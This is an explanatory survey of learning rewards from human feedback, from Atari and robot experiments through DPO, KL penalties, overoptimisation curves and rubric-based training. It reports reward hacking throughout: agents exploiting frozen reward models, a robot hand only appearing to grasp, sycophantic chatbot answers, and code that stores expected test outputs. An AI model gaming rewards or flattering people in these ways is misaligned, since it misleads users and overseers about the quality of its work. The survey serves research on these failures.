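Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained by a comparable algorithm on the real score. An agent that explores at random seldom overtakes a car and so rarely scores, but people also rewarded the agent for getting closer to other cars. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In most games, people's answers were about as useful as the program's answers or slightly less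 useful.

The comparison between people and the program is rough because each result with human feedback comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks.

The best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot doing backflips, has no true reward to compare with. The robot learned to flip and land upright each time from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers judged these clips themselves, so the demonstrations show what the method can do with well-informed annotators. They published videos as evidence of success.

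They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would soon save little money. In *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) argues that the number still matters for other uses, because methods of this kind need more than 500 judgements, which is probably too many for a farmer who wants advice suited to their own priorities. Several contractors shared the work in 2017, but sharing it doesn't help when the aim is to learn what one person wants.

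### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which were necessary. A program gave the feedback in all of these tests.

**Comparisons or scores.** In one version, the predictor learned from the true total reward of each clip instead of from comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. In the Atari games, the researchers had already reduced rewards to little more than their sign, and neither format was consistently better. The test therefore concerns how easily a network learns from each format, not whether people rate clips less reliably than they compare them.

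On the robot tasks, agents needed many more comparisons when the judge saw single frames instead of clips. Longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. People needed some time to understand what was happening in a clip, and beyond that, their judging time rose in proportion to its length. The researchers chose the shortest clip length at which this initial time no longer made up most of the total.

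**Choosing questions.** On some tasks, picking pairs of clips on which the three predictors disagreed gave worse results than picking pairs at random. Akrour suggests that this method explores too much, because the agent needs an accurate reward only for the kinds of behaviour it might adopt. He cites a 2024 study by Hu and others that drew random pairs from the agent's most recent behaviour, used a single reward model and did better than earlier methods. He also asks whether people could rank such clips, since clips from one policy may look very similar.

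In one test, the predictor learned only from comparisons collected at the beginning of training. It captured only part of the true reward, and the agent maximised that part in strange ways. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

A beginner at Pong mostly misses the ball, so comparisons of beginners' clips can teach a predictor that missing is bad, but little about how to beat an opponent. This is a reasonable explanation of the rallies, though the researchers say only that the range of situations changed as the agent learned. When they kept collecting comparisons, annotators or the program could rate an unproductive rally lower once the agent began to produce it.

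### Frozen reward models in Atari

The reward predictor for the Pong agents had been trained only on beginners' play. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested whether a predictor would be safe to reuse if it had been trained on comparisons collected throughout an agent's training. They first trained agents on nine Atari games, using up to 6,800 such comparisons. They then froze the reward predictor from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

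The new agents did not do significantly better in any of the games, although a finished reward model should have made the task easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The predicted reward rose sharply while the real score fell, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model that the first agent had not.

This finding is more worrying than the Pong rallies because the frozen models had learned from good play as well as bad, yet their accuracy still depended on how the first agent had explored. A new agent explores differently and can reach situations that nobody compared. The score also sometimes fell temporarily while the reward model was still learning, especially if the answers contained errors. But Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped.

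This fix depends on a judge who can recognise the fault. In most of these experiments, the judge was a program that knew the true score, so it always marked down clips that showed the agent exploiting a loophole. Human annotators were less reliable. Ibarz and colleagues found that people tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent moved in a promising direction. This created "reward pits", where the agent repeated a useless movement that earned approval. Agents did clearly worse with human feedback than with the program's feedback in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

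The study also found that agents that learned only from comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where random play almost never achieves anything. All their clips were poor, so people had nothing useful to prefer, and better feedback alone could not fix this. Agents that started with a few human demonstrations produced better clips. Across the nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

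Ibarz and colleagues also dropped the three predictors. They found that choosing clips by disagreement was no better than choosing at random and slowed updates to the reward model.

### Direct preference optimisation

For several years, RLHF systems followed the 2017 pattern of fitting a reward model and then training a policy on it. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and co-authors showed how to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, a method they called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

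The method starts from a fact about policy optimisation with a KL penalty. If the penalty has weight *β*, the best policy *π* multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer, *π*₀, by e^(*r*/*β*) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Turning this around gives the reward in terms of the policy:

*r*(answer) = *β* ln(*π*(answer)/*π*₀(answer)) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it disappears when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another:

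P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−*g*), where *g* = *β* ln(*π*(A)/*π*₀(A)) − *β* ln(*π*(B)/*π*₀(B))

Training adjusts *π* so that this formula predicts the annotators' choices. The language model thus takes the place of the reward model.

Suppose the starting model gives the nervous speaker the blunt reply 60% of the time and the warm one 40%, annotators choose the warm reply six times in seven, and *β* is 1. A reward model would learn to score the warm reply ln 6, or 1.79, higher than the blunt one. Policy optimisation would then weight the warm reply by 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 and the blunt one by 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which gives probabilities of 80% and 20%. DPO reaches the same probabilities in one step, because at those values *g* is ln(0.8/0.4) − ln(0.2/0.6) = 1.79, which equals the reward gap.

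DPO returns to the first of the three routes, since the program learns a policy directly from comparisons. Wirth and colleagues had described the general aim similarly in 2017, saying that a policy satisfies a preference if it makes the preferred trajectory more probable than the other. DPO measures these probabilities relative to the starting model's. Akrour groups DPO with the method of Fürnkranz and colleagues, as two ways to get from preferences to behaviour without a reward. Wilson's method is closer to DPO, though, because Fürnkranz's program first trained classifiers to compare actions.

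DPO also avoids the main weakness of Wilson's method, which needs a measure of how far apart two behaviours are. A language model can calculate the probability of any text, so DPO can compare probabilities instead. The derivation of DPO starts from the reward and KL penalty of ordinary RLHF, so it reached the first route by way of the third, and its resemblance to Wilson's method is not evidence that it descends from that method.

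Comparisons that cover too few replies are still a danger with this shortcut. Suppose training lowers the warm reply from 40% to 10% and the blunt one from 60% to 2.5%. *g* is still 1.79, so the loss is the same as before, but the model now gives other replies 87.5% of the time, and no annotator has judged them. In ordinary RLHF, the KL penalty would count against this shift because the program applies it to answers the model actually writes, whereas plain DPO uses only the answers in its dataset.

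### Do outdated comparisons mislead chatbots?

Engineers who train a chatbot on last year's comparisons are in a similar position to the researchers with the frozen Atari models. As the chatbot changes, it writes answers unlike those that annotators saw, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. The fault is the same if the predicted reward rises while the answers get worse, and if new comparisons of the chatbot's current answers correct the problem.

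The problem may be milder in language models. The Atari agents in the frozen-model test started from scratch and could drift into any behaviour, whereas a chatbot starts from a model that already writes sensible text, and the KL penalty keeps it close to that starting point. The penalty offers less protection if a company trains in several rounds and resets the starting point each time, because small permitted changes can add up.

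With the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, approval looked good while the answers got worse, as can happen when comparisons are outdated. But the update included fresher data, so outdated comparisons are not the obvious cause.

The episode also casts doubt on collecting new comparisons as a remedy. New comparisons stopped the Atari agents from exploiting loopholes because the judge knew the real score. When a chatbot starts to flatter people, they may prefer the flattering answers in new comparisons too. Comparing newer answers would also not fix the inconsistent scoring that Ghafouri and colleagues reported in 2026.

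The case for a recurrence is therefore incomplete. The cause can arise in any chatbot whose answers have moved away from those its annotators judged, but neither the GPT-4o update nor the 2026 findings on inconsistency isolate its effect. Researchers could test it by repeating the frozen-model experiment with a chatbot. They would train one copy on a fixed reward model and another on a reward model they kept updating with comparisons of that copy's latest answers, using the same total number of comparisons for each. Independent experts who had checked the facts would then judge both copies' answers. If only the first copy got worse as its predicted reward rose, outdated comparisons would be the cause. If both got worse, the more likely cause would be the annotators' judgements.

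## Training text generators against a score

An Atari agent picks one of a few joystick moves at a time, while a text generator picks each word from a vocabulary of 10,000 or more and normally gets a score only for the finished text. Language researchers began training neural text generators on such scores around 2015. They had no reward model and instead used formulas that count how many words the output shares with a human-written text.

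### How a score changes the next word

In ordinary training, a language model learns from human-written text to give more probability to whichever word the writer used next. A policy gradient instead trains the model on its own text, which a program scores. If the score is above average, training makes the words the model chose more likely, and if it is below average, less likely.

Suppose a model is about to start its advice to the nervous speaker, and gives "relax" a probability of 80% and "practise" 20%. Answers that start with "practise" earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the average reward is 0.2. The model holds a raw number for each word, which it converts into a probability. After each attempt, training changes each word's number by:

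change = *η* × (*r* − *m*) × (*c* − *p*)

Here *r* is the reward for this attempt, *m* is the average reward, and *p* is the word's probability. The variable *c* is 1 for the word the model chose and 0 for the other, and *η* is the step size, which is 1 in the table.

| Word chosen | Reward minus average | Change for "practise" | Change for "relax" | New chance of "practise" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
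| practise | 0.8 | +0.64 | −0.64 | 47% |
| relax | −0.2 | +0.04 | −0.04 | 21% |

Both attempts make "practise" more likely, but the change is 16 times as large when the model picks the better word, which it does only one time in five. In a long answer, every word shares the same final reward, so a good word in a poor sentence loses probability too. Real training therefore has to use much smaller steps and average over many attempts.

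In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues used REINFORCE, a policy gradient algorithm from 1992, to train models that write translations, headlines and picture captions. They wanted to fix two weaknesses of ordinary training. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own, so one bad word can lead to more. Training also works word by word, while researchers judge the whole output, usually with BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries. BLEU measures how many of the output's word sequences, up to four words long, also occur in a human translation, and it penalises short output. ROUGE typically measures how much of a human-written summary turns up in the output. Neither score changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, so ordinary training cannot optimise it, but REINFORCE can because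 it needs only the final score.

Ranzato's group never got plain REINFORCE to work starting from a random model. There are 10⁴⁰ ways to string together ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and nearly all of them are gibberish, so a random model has almost no chance of finding good text. The group's method, MIXER, first trained the model in the ordinary way, then applied REINFORCE to only the last two or three words of each text and gradually extended it towards the beginning. RLHF also starts from a model that can already write, which makes good answers common enough to find.

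### Higher scores and broken sentences

MIXER raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 for German-to-English translation, and ROUGE from 13.01 to 16.22 for headlines. The main experiments included no human ratings. A headline model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of a model with ordinary training alone. Both measures are supposed to track quality, so this drop now looks like a warning.

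*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) added human ratings to the evaluation. Google's researchers trained English-to-French models in the ordinary way, then refined them with reinforcement learning, using a variant of BLEU that works better on single sentences. Refinement raised the BLEU score of eight combined models by 0.81 points. But when people fluent in both languages rated translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), refinement barely changed the average rating. Human translations averaged 4.82, so there was room for improvement. The researchers offered three possible reasons: too few sentences, a BLEU gain too small for people to notice, or a mismatch between BLEU and what people value. They left reinforcement learning out of their later experiments on Google's production data.

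*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) shows how training against a score can make text worse. The system summarised news articles, with a form of ROUGE as its reward. Its summary of a report about the racing driver Jenson Button starts sensibly but ends in fragments such as "In. . . And. ." It still scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, while the ordinary model's summary scored 41.58. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance.

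| System | Training | Overlap score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's translator | ordinary | BLEU 40.35 | 4.46 out of 6 |
| Google's translator | ordinary, then refined on the score | BLEU 41.16 | 4.44 out of 6 |
| News summariser | ordinary | ROUGE-1 38.30 | readability 6.76 out of 10 |
| News summariser | score only | ROUGE-1 41.16 | readability 4.18 out of 10 |
| News summariser | score mixed with ordinary training | ROUGE-1 39.87 | readability 7.04 out of 10 |

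Relevance followed the same pattern as readability. Paulus and colleagues had also tried rewarding matching word pairs, but the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. They addressed this by keeping some ordinary next-word training alongside the reward, which gave up part of the ROUGE gain but produced the summaries people liked best. The paper's abstract reports the score of 41.16 next to the good human ratings, but the score came from the version trained on the reward alone, and the ratings came from the version that combined both kinds of training.

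As with NJFun, the telephone guide, the problem showed only because the researchers also collected measures that they had not optimised.

### Scores learned from people's ratings

Averaged over many articles, ROUGE ranks summarisers much as people do. Training, however, depends on telling good summaries of a single article from mediocre ones. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) tested ROUGE on this using crowd workers' ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, collected for an earlier study. For individual summaries, the correlation between ROUGE and the ratings was only about 0.3. People considered about 40% of the summaries with good ROUGE scores to be good.

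Böhm's group then fitted a reward model to the ratings. It scored summaries against the article, without a human-written summary for comparison, and its scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with people's ratings. The group trained an existing summariser with this reward instead of ROUGE. The ROUGE-1 score fell from 40.9 to 39.2, while the average human rating, on a scale from 1 to 3, rose from 1.75 to 2.20. People rated the new version higher for 75% of the articles and the old version higher for 15%.

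This is the opposite of the result with Jenson Button, and good evidence that the choice of score had caused the problem. The test was small, with 20 articles and three raters. The researchers also manually capped the new summaries at roughly the length of the old ones, so it isn't clear what kind of summaries the learned reward would have produced without a cap.

Translation researchers had simulated human ratings a little earlier. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, trained a translation model on artificial ratings that they had made noisy and skewed, like real ones. An attempt to learn from real ratings, using 148,000 star ratings that shoppers had given to translated product titles, failed.

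In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler suspected that the shoppers' ratings were too unreliable and set out to collect better ones. Sixteen students rated 800 translations of TED talks on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared the same translations in pairs. Agreement was 0.23 among the students who rated and 0.24 among those who compared, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure for ratings rose to 0.28 after an adjustment for each rater's leniency, which is not possible with comparisons.

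The team fitted one reward model to the ratings and another to the comparisons, using the formula from Christiano and colleagues for the second. Training with the ratings model raised BLEU from 27.0 to 28.1, and training with the comparisons model raised it to 27.8. Comparisons were therefore no more useful for training than ratings, and they were no more consistent between people either. Böhm's group, by contrast, got a better reward model when they turned ratings into comparisons. But those comparisons came from the same ratings, so their result concerns the fitting formula and not what people find easier to judge.

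Two details weaken the translation result. Kreutzer and colleagues measured the improvement with BLEU and did not ask anyone to rate the new translations. Because 800 translations are very few, they also drew about 80% of the reward model's training batches from other translations, which they had scored with a sentence-level version of BLEU, so some of the gain may come from imitating BLEU.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) later criticized OpenAI's work on text because nobody had evaluated how reliable its comparisons were. Stiennon and colleagues did measure how often their annotators agreed with the researchers, so the criticism is a little unfair to them. It is still valid for consistency, because agreement with researchers does not show whether an annotator would make the same choice twice.

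The translation team also limited how much the translator could explore during training, so that it would not produce sentences unlike any the reward model had learned to score. The KL penalty serves the same purpose more systematically.

### Paying to move away from the starting model

The penalty comes from control theory. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) describes a version in which a system has "passive" dynamics, the way it would move if nobody steered it. A controller can push the system towards better states but incurs a penalty for overriding these dynamics. Without the penalty, the best controller would move the system straight to the best state. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2014) credits this class of problems to Emanuel Todorov's 2006 work.

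Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the idea to neural networks that write sequences. A network trained on real examples takes the place of the passive dynamics, and a copy of it learns to earn reward while paying for every departure from the original. In the notation now common in RLHF, training maximises:

average reward − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀), where KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀) = Σ *π*(*y*) ln(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*))

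The sum covers every possible answer *y*. The starting model gives an answer with probability *π*₀(*y*), the new policy gives it with probability *π*(*y*), and *β* sets how strongly the new policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. In the earlier example of the nervous speaker, the starting model gives the warm reply 40% of the time. That reply scores 1.79, the blunt one scores 0, and *β* is 1.

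| Share of warm replies | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (starting model) | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 1.43 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 1.79 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Without the penalty, the policy would give the warm reply every time, but with it the best policy does so 80% of the time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, where the starting model is the prior, the reward acts as evidence, and the best policy combines them. On this view, the penalty is part of the goal because it preserves what the model had already learned about language.

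Jaques and her co-authors first tried the method on melodies. In the output of a network trained on 30,000 songs, 63% of notes belonged to excessively repeated passages. The team then rewarded the network for following rules based on a composition textbook, such as staying in key and not repeating notes. After this training, excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies in a study with 192 ratings. A version trained on the rules alone drifted so far that its notes were almost as improbable under the original network as random ones. Listeners did not hear that version, so the study shows that the rules helped but not how much the penalty added.

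The second test, on designing drug-like molecules, shows a limit of the penalty. The network wrote molecules as strings of letters, and a chemistry program rewarded valid strings with useful properties. The team noticed that the network could exploit this reward by writing "N", a valid but trivial molecule, or a long chain of carbon atoms. They added penalties for strings that were shorter, or had longer carbon chains, than any in the training data. Even then, the molecules were simpler than before, and a standard measure of their resemblance to drugs fell from 0.68 to 0.42. One reason, according to Jaques and colleagues, is that the original network already gave carbon a very high probability. A KL penalty discourages output that is unlikely under the starting model, so it does little to prevent faults to which that model already gives a high probability.

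The penalty can also fail to suppress rare output if the reward model overrates it enough. Suppose the starting model writes a particular string of nonsense once in a million answers, and *β* is 1. If the reward model overrates the nonsense by 5 points relative to every other answer, the best policy writes it only about once in 6,700 answers. If the error is 20 points, the best policy writes almost nothing else. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this result. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that huge ones are extremely rare, relaxing the penalty can lead to policies of ever higher true quality. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that future ones may not be.

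### Putting the parts together, 2019 to 2022

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined a pretrained language model, a reward model fitted to comparisons, a policy gradient and a KL penalty. In a trial run, they replaced the annotators with a program that recognises positive reviews. They found that letting the model move further from its starting point increased the reward but made the text less natural. Their summarisers also copied sentences from the source, and a penalty for unnatural text would do little to stop this because copied sentences read naturally.

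*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) used the same parts but gave people a wider range of material to compare. For each Reddit post, annotators compared summaries from the current model, the starting model, human writers and several simpler systems. The team could then repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's summaries. They trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that limits how far the model moves in each update. The KL penalty measures the model's total distance from the starting model, which can grow large over many small updates.

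For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues extended this method from summaries to instructions of every kind. During reinforcement learning, their main version also continued some of the language model's original training on ordinary text, much as Paulus's group had done to keep summaries readable. Ouyang and colleagues report that annotators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Unlike the ROUGE experiments, this one trained the model using predictions of the same kind of judgement that annotators later used to evaluate it. The result is strong evidence that the method produces answers people prefer, but an error that annotators consistently overlook would affect both the training and the test.

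### Goodhart's law on a curve

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Researchers knew by 2022 that this could happen to a reward model, but it was harder to find out how soon it happens, because each measurement needs many human judgements.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the cost of human labelling by using a large reward model instead of human labellers. The large model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and used the large one to check whether the answers had really improved.

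The simpler of their two methods, best-of-*n*, leaves the language model unchanged. It writes *n* answers, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. This moves the output away from the starting model by a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With four answers, that is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64. Gao's team measured distance as *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which is 0.8 in this case. They found that the true reward, the large model's score, followed a simple curve:

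*R* = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

The number *a* sets how fast true reward rises at first, and *b* sets how fast the small model's errors reduce the gain. True reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The table uses *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1.

| Distance *d* | True reward | Number of answers to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 147 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 22,000 |
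| 5 | 2.5 | 200 billion |
| 10 | 0 | 7 × 10⁴³ |

The experiments stopped at 60,000 answers, a distance of about 3.2, so the last two rows only illustrate the formula. Smaller reward models have a larger *b*, which moves the peak into the tested range. If *b* is 0.25, true reward peaks at a distance of 2 and falls to zero at 4. The small model's own score keeps rising, so an engineer who watches only that score sees steady progress. The researchers chose the curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

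With policy gradients, true reward also rose and then fell, following a slightly different formula, and the model moved much further from its starting point for the same gain. A KL penalty slowed this movement, but Gao and colleagues found that at any given distance, true reward was about the same with or without it. The penalty therefore did not lead to better answers than stopping training at the right moment, though the researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

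Training against a score lowers true quality only if the score's errors get worse as the answers become less like the training data. For example, if longer answers were better in every comparison used to train the reward model, it may keep rewarding length long after the extra words have stopped helping. Random errors alone would shrink the gain in quality without reversing it. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average, so choosing answers with higher scores still improves quality on average.

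New comparisons help with this, as they did for the Pong agents. Gao's team calculated that dividing the training into *k* rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add *bd* ln *k* to the true reward of a model trained by policy gradient. With *b* = 0.1, *d* = 5 and four rounds, the gain is about 0.7. The calculation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same from round to round, which the team did not test.

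The large reward model used by Gao's team also differs from human annotators because its score was defined as the truth. Real annotators can prefer an answer that only looks good or that flatters them. Gao's team mention a robot hand in the 2017 project that learned to appear to grasp a ball. Their curve leaves out mistakes of this kind.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found nearly the same curve for direct preference optimisation and related methods, using GPT-4 to judge quality. Research on reward models is also incomplete. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study varied the number of comparisons but found no clear law for its effect. Such a law would help companies decide how many annotators to hire.

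### Rubrics and AI judges

By 2026, many developers were training language models with rubrics, which are written checklists for each task. Another language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for things to avoid. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights, and it stays between 0 and 1.

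A rubric makes the standard explicit, but when the item scores are added up, a response can fail an important item and make up the points on easy ones. For example, if a user asks how much of a medicine to take, a response that gives the wrong dose could still score well for being clear and polite.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 4 | yes | no |
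| Lists side effects | 2 | no | yes |
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | no | yes |
| Has clear headings | 2 | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.4** | **0.6** |

Training on this rubric would favour an answer with the wrong dose. One alternative in the paper gives credit for a group of criteria only if an answer meets them all, so meeting some can't make up for missing another. But if the groups are large, most early attempts will earn nothing and the model will have little to learn from.

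*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric-based reward can fail. The AI judge may give credit for criteria that stronger judges say the answer did not meet, a problem that a better judge reduces. Or the judge may apply the rubric correctly, but the rubric leaves something out. To isolate the second failure, the researchers had strong AI judges compare a trained model with the model it started from, once using the rubric and once without it. The trained model won on the rubric but lost on overall quality, because the rubric rewarded covering every point more directly than it penalised long-windedness, factual drift and irrelevance.

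This result repeats Paulus's with a far more sophisticated score. In both cases, the score left out part of what makes a text good, and judging the text as a whole revealed the fault. This case meets the first two conditions for a recurrence more clearly than the sycophantic GPT-4o update, where nobody isolated the cause. Unlike in Paulus's case, AI judges assessed overall quality, and they may have blind spots of their own. However, both comparisons used the same class of judge, so a general weakness in the judges would not easily explain the reversal.

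*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that training on rubrics also produces the rise and later decline of Gao's curve on tasks unlike those used in training. It leaves out some criteria at random at every step so that the model cannot learn to satisfy one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, much as Jaques's team added penalties after seeing the carbon chains. It also cites other 2026 work on models that exploit an AI judge's hidden biases, and on models that meet a rubric's literal criteria while their answers get worse overall.

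The old remedies therefore still apply, with the same limits. Dropping criteria at random makes it harder to exploit any one of them, but it cannot add a quality that nobody wrote down. A repair helps only with faults that someone has already found. A stronger judge removes errors in applying the rubric, but otherwise replacing a reward model with a judge and a rubric only changes the source of the faults, from what the reward model failed to learn to what the rubric's author left out and what the judge tends to favour.

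### Rewards that a program can check

For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a judge. A program compares the final number with the known answer, or runs the code against a set of tests. This removes the part of the problem that Gao's team measured, because the check doesn't use fitted scores, which become less accurate as the model's answers change.

But a reward that a program calculates without error can still be the wrong reward. Programs calculated BLEU and ROUGE scores correctly for every broken summary. The molecules are a closer precedent, because the chemistry software correctly classified "N" as a valid molecule. NJFun's reward was also checkable, but its callers completed more tasks without liking the system any better.

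The more of the goal a check covers, the less room there is for over-optimisation. If a user wants a proof of a precisely stated theorem, a proof checker covers nearly all of the goal, so over-optimisation is not a problem in practice. Tests of a computer program cover less because they check only some inputs. Code that stores the expected outputs for ten tests will pass all ten and fail on an eleventh input. Hidden or randomly generated tests would catch that trick, as long as they cover the cases users care about, but they would not catch working code that nobody else can read or maintain. Developers who also want readable code have to add a rubric or a reward model for it, and that part of the reward can again be over-optimised.
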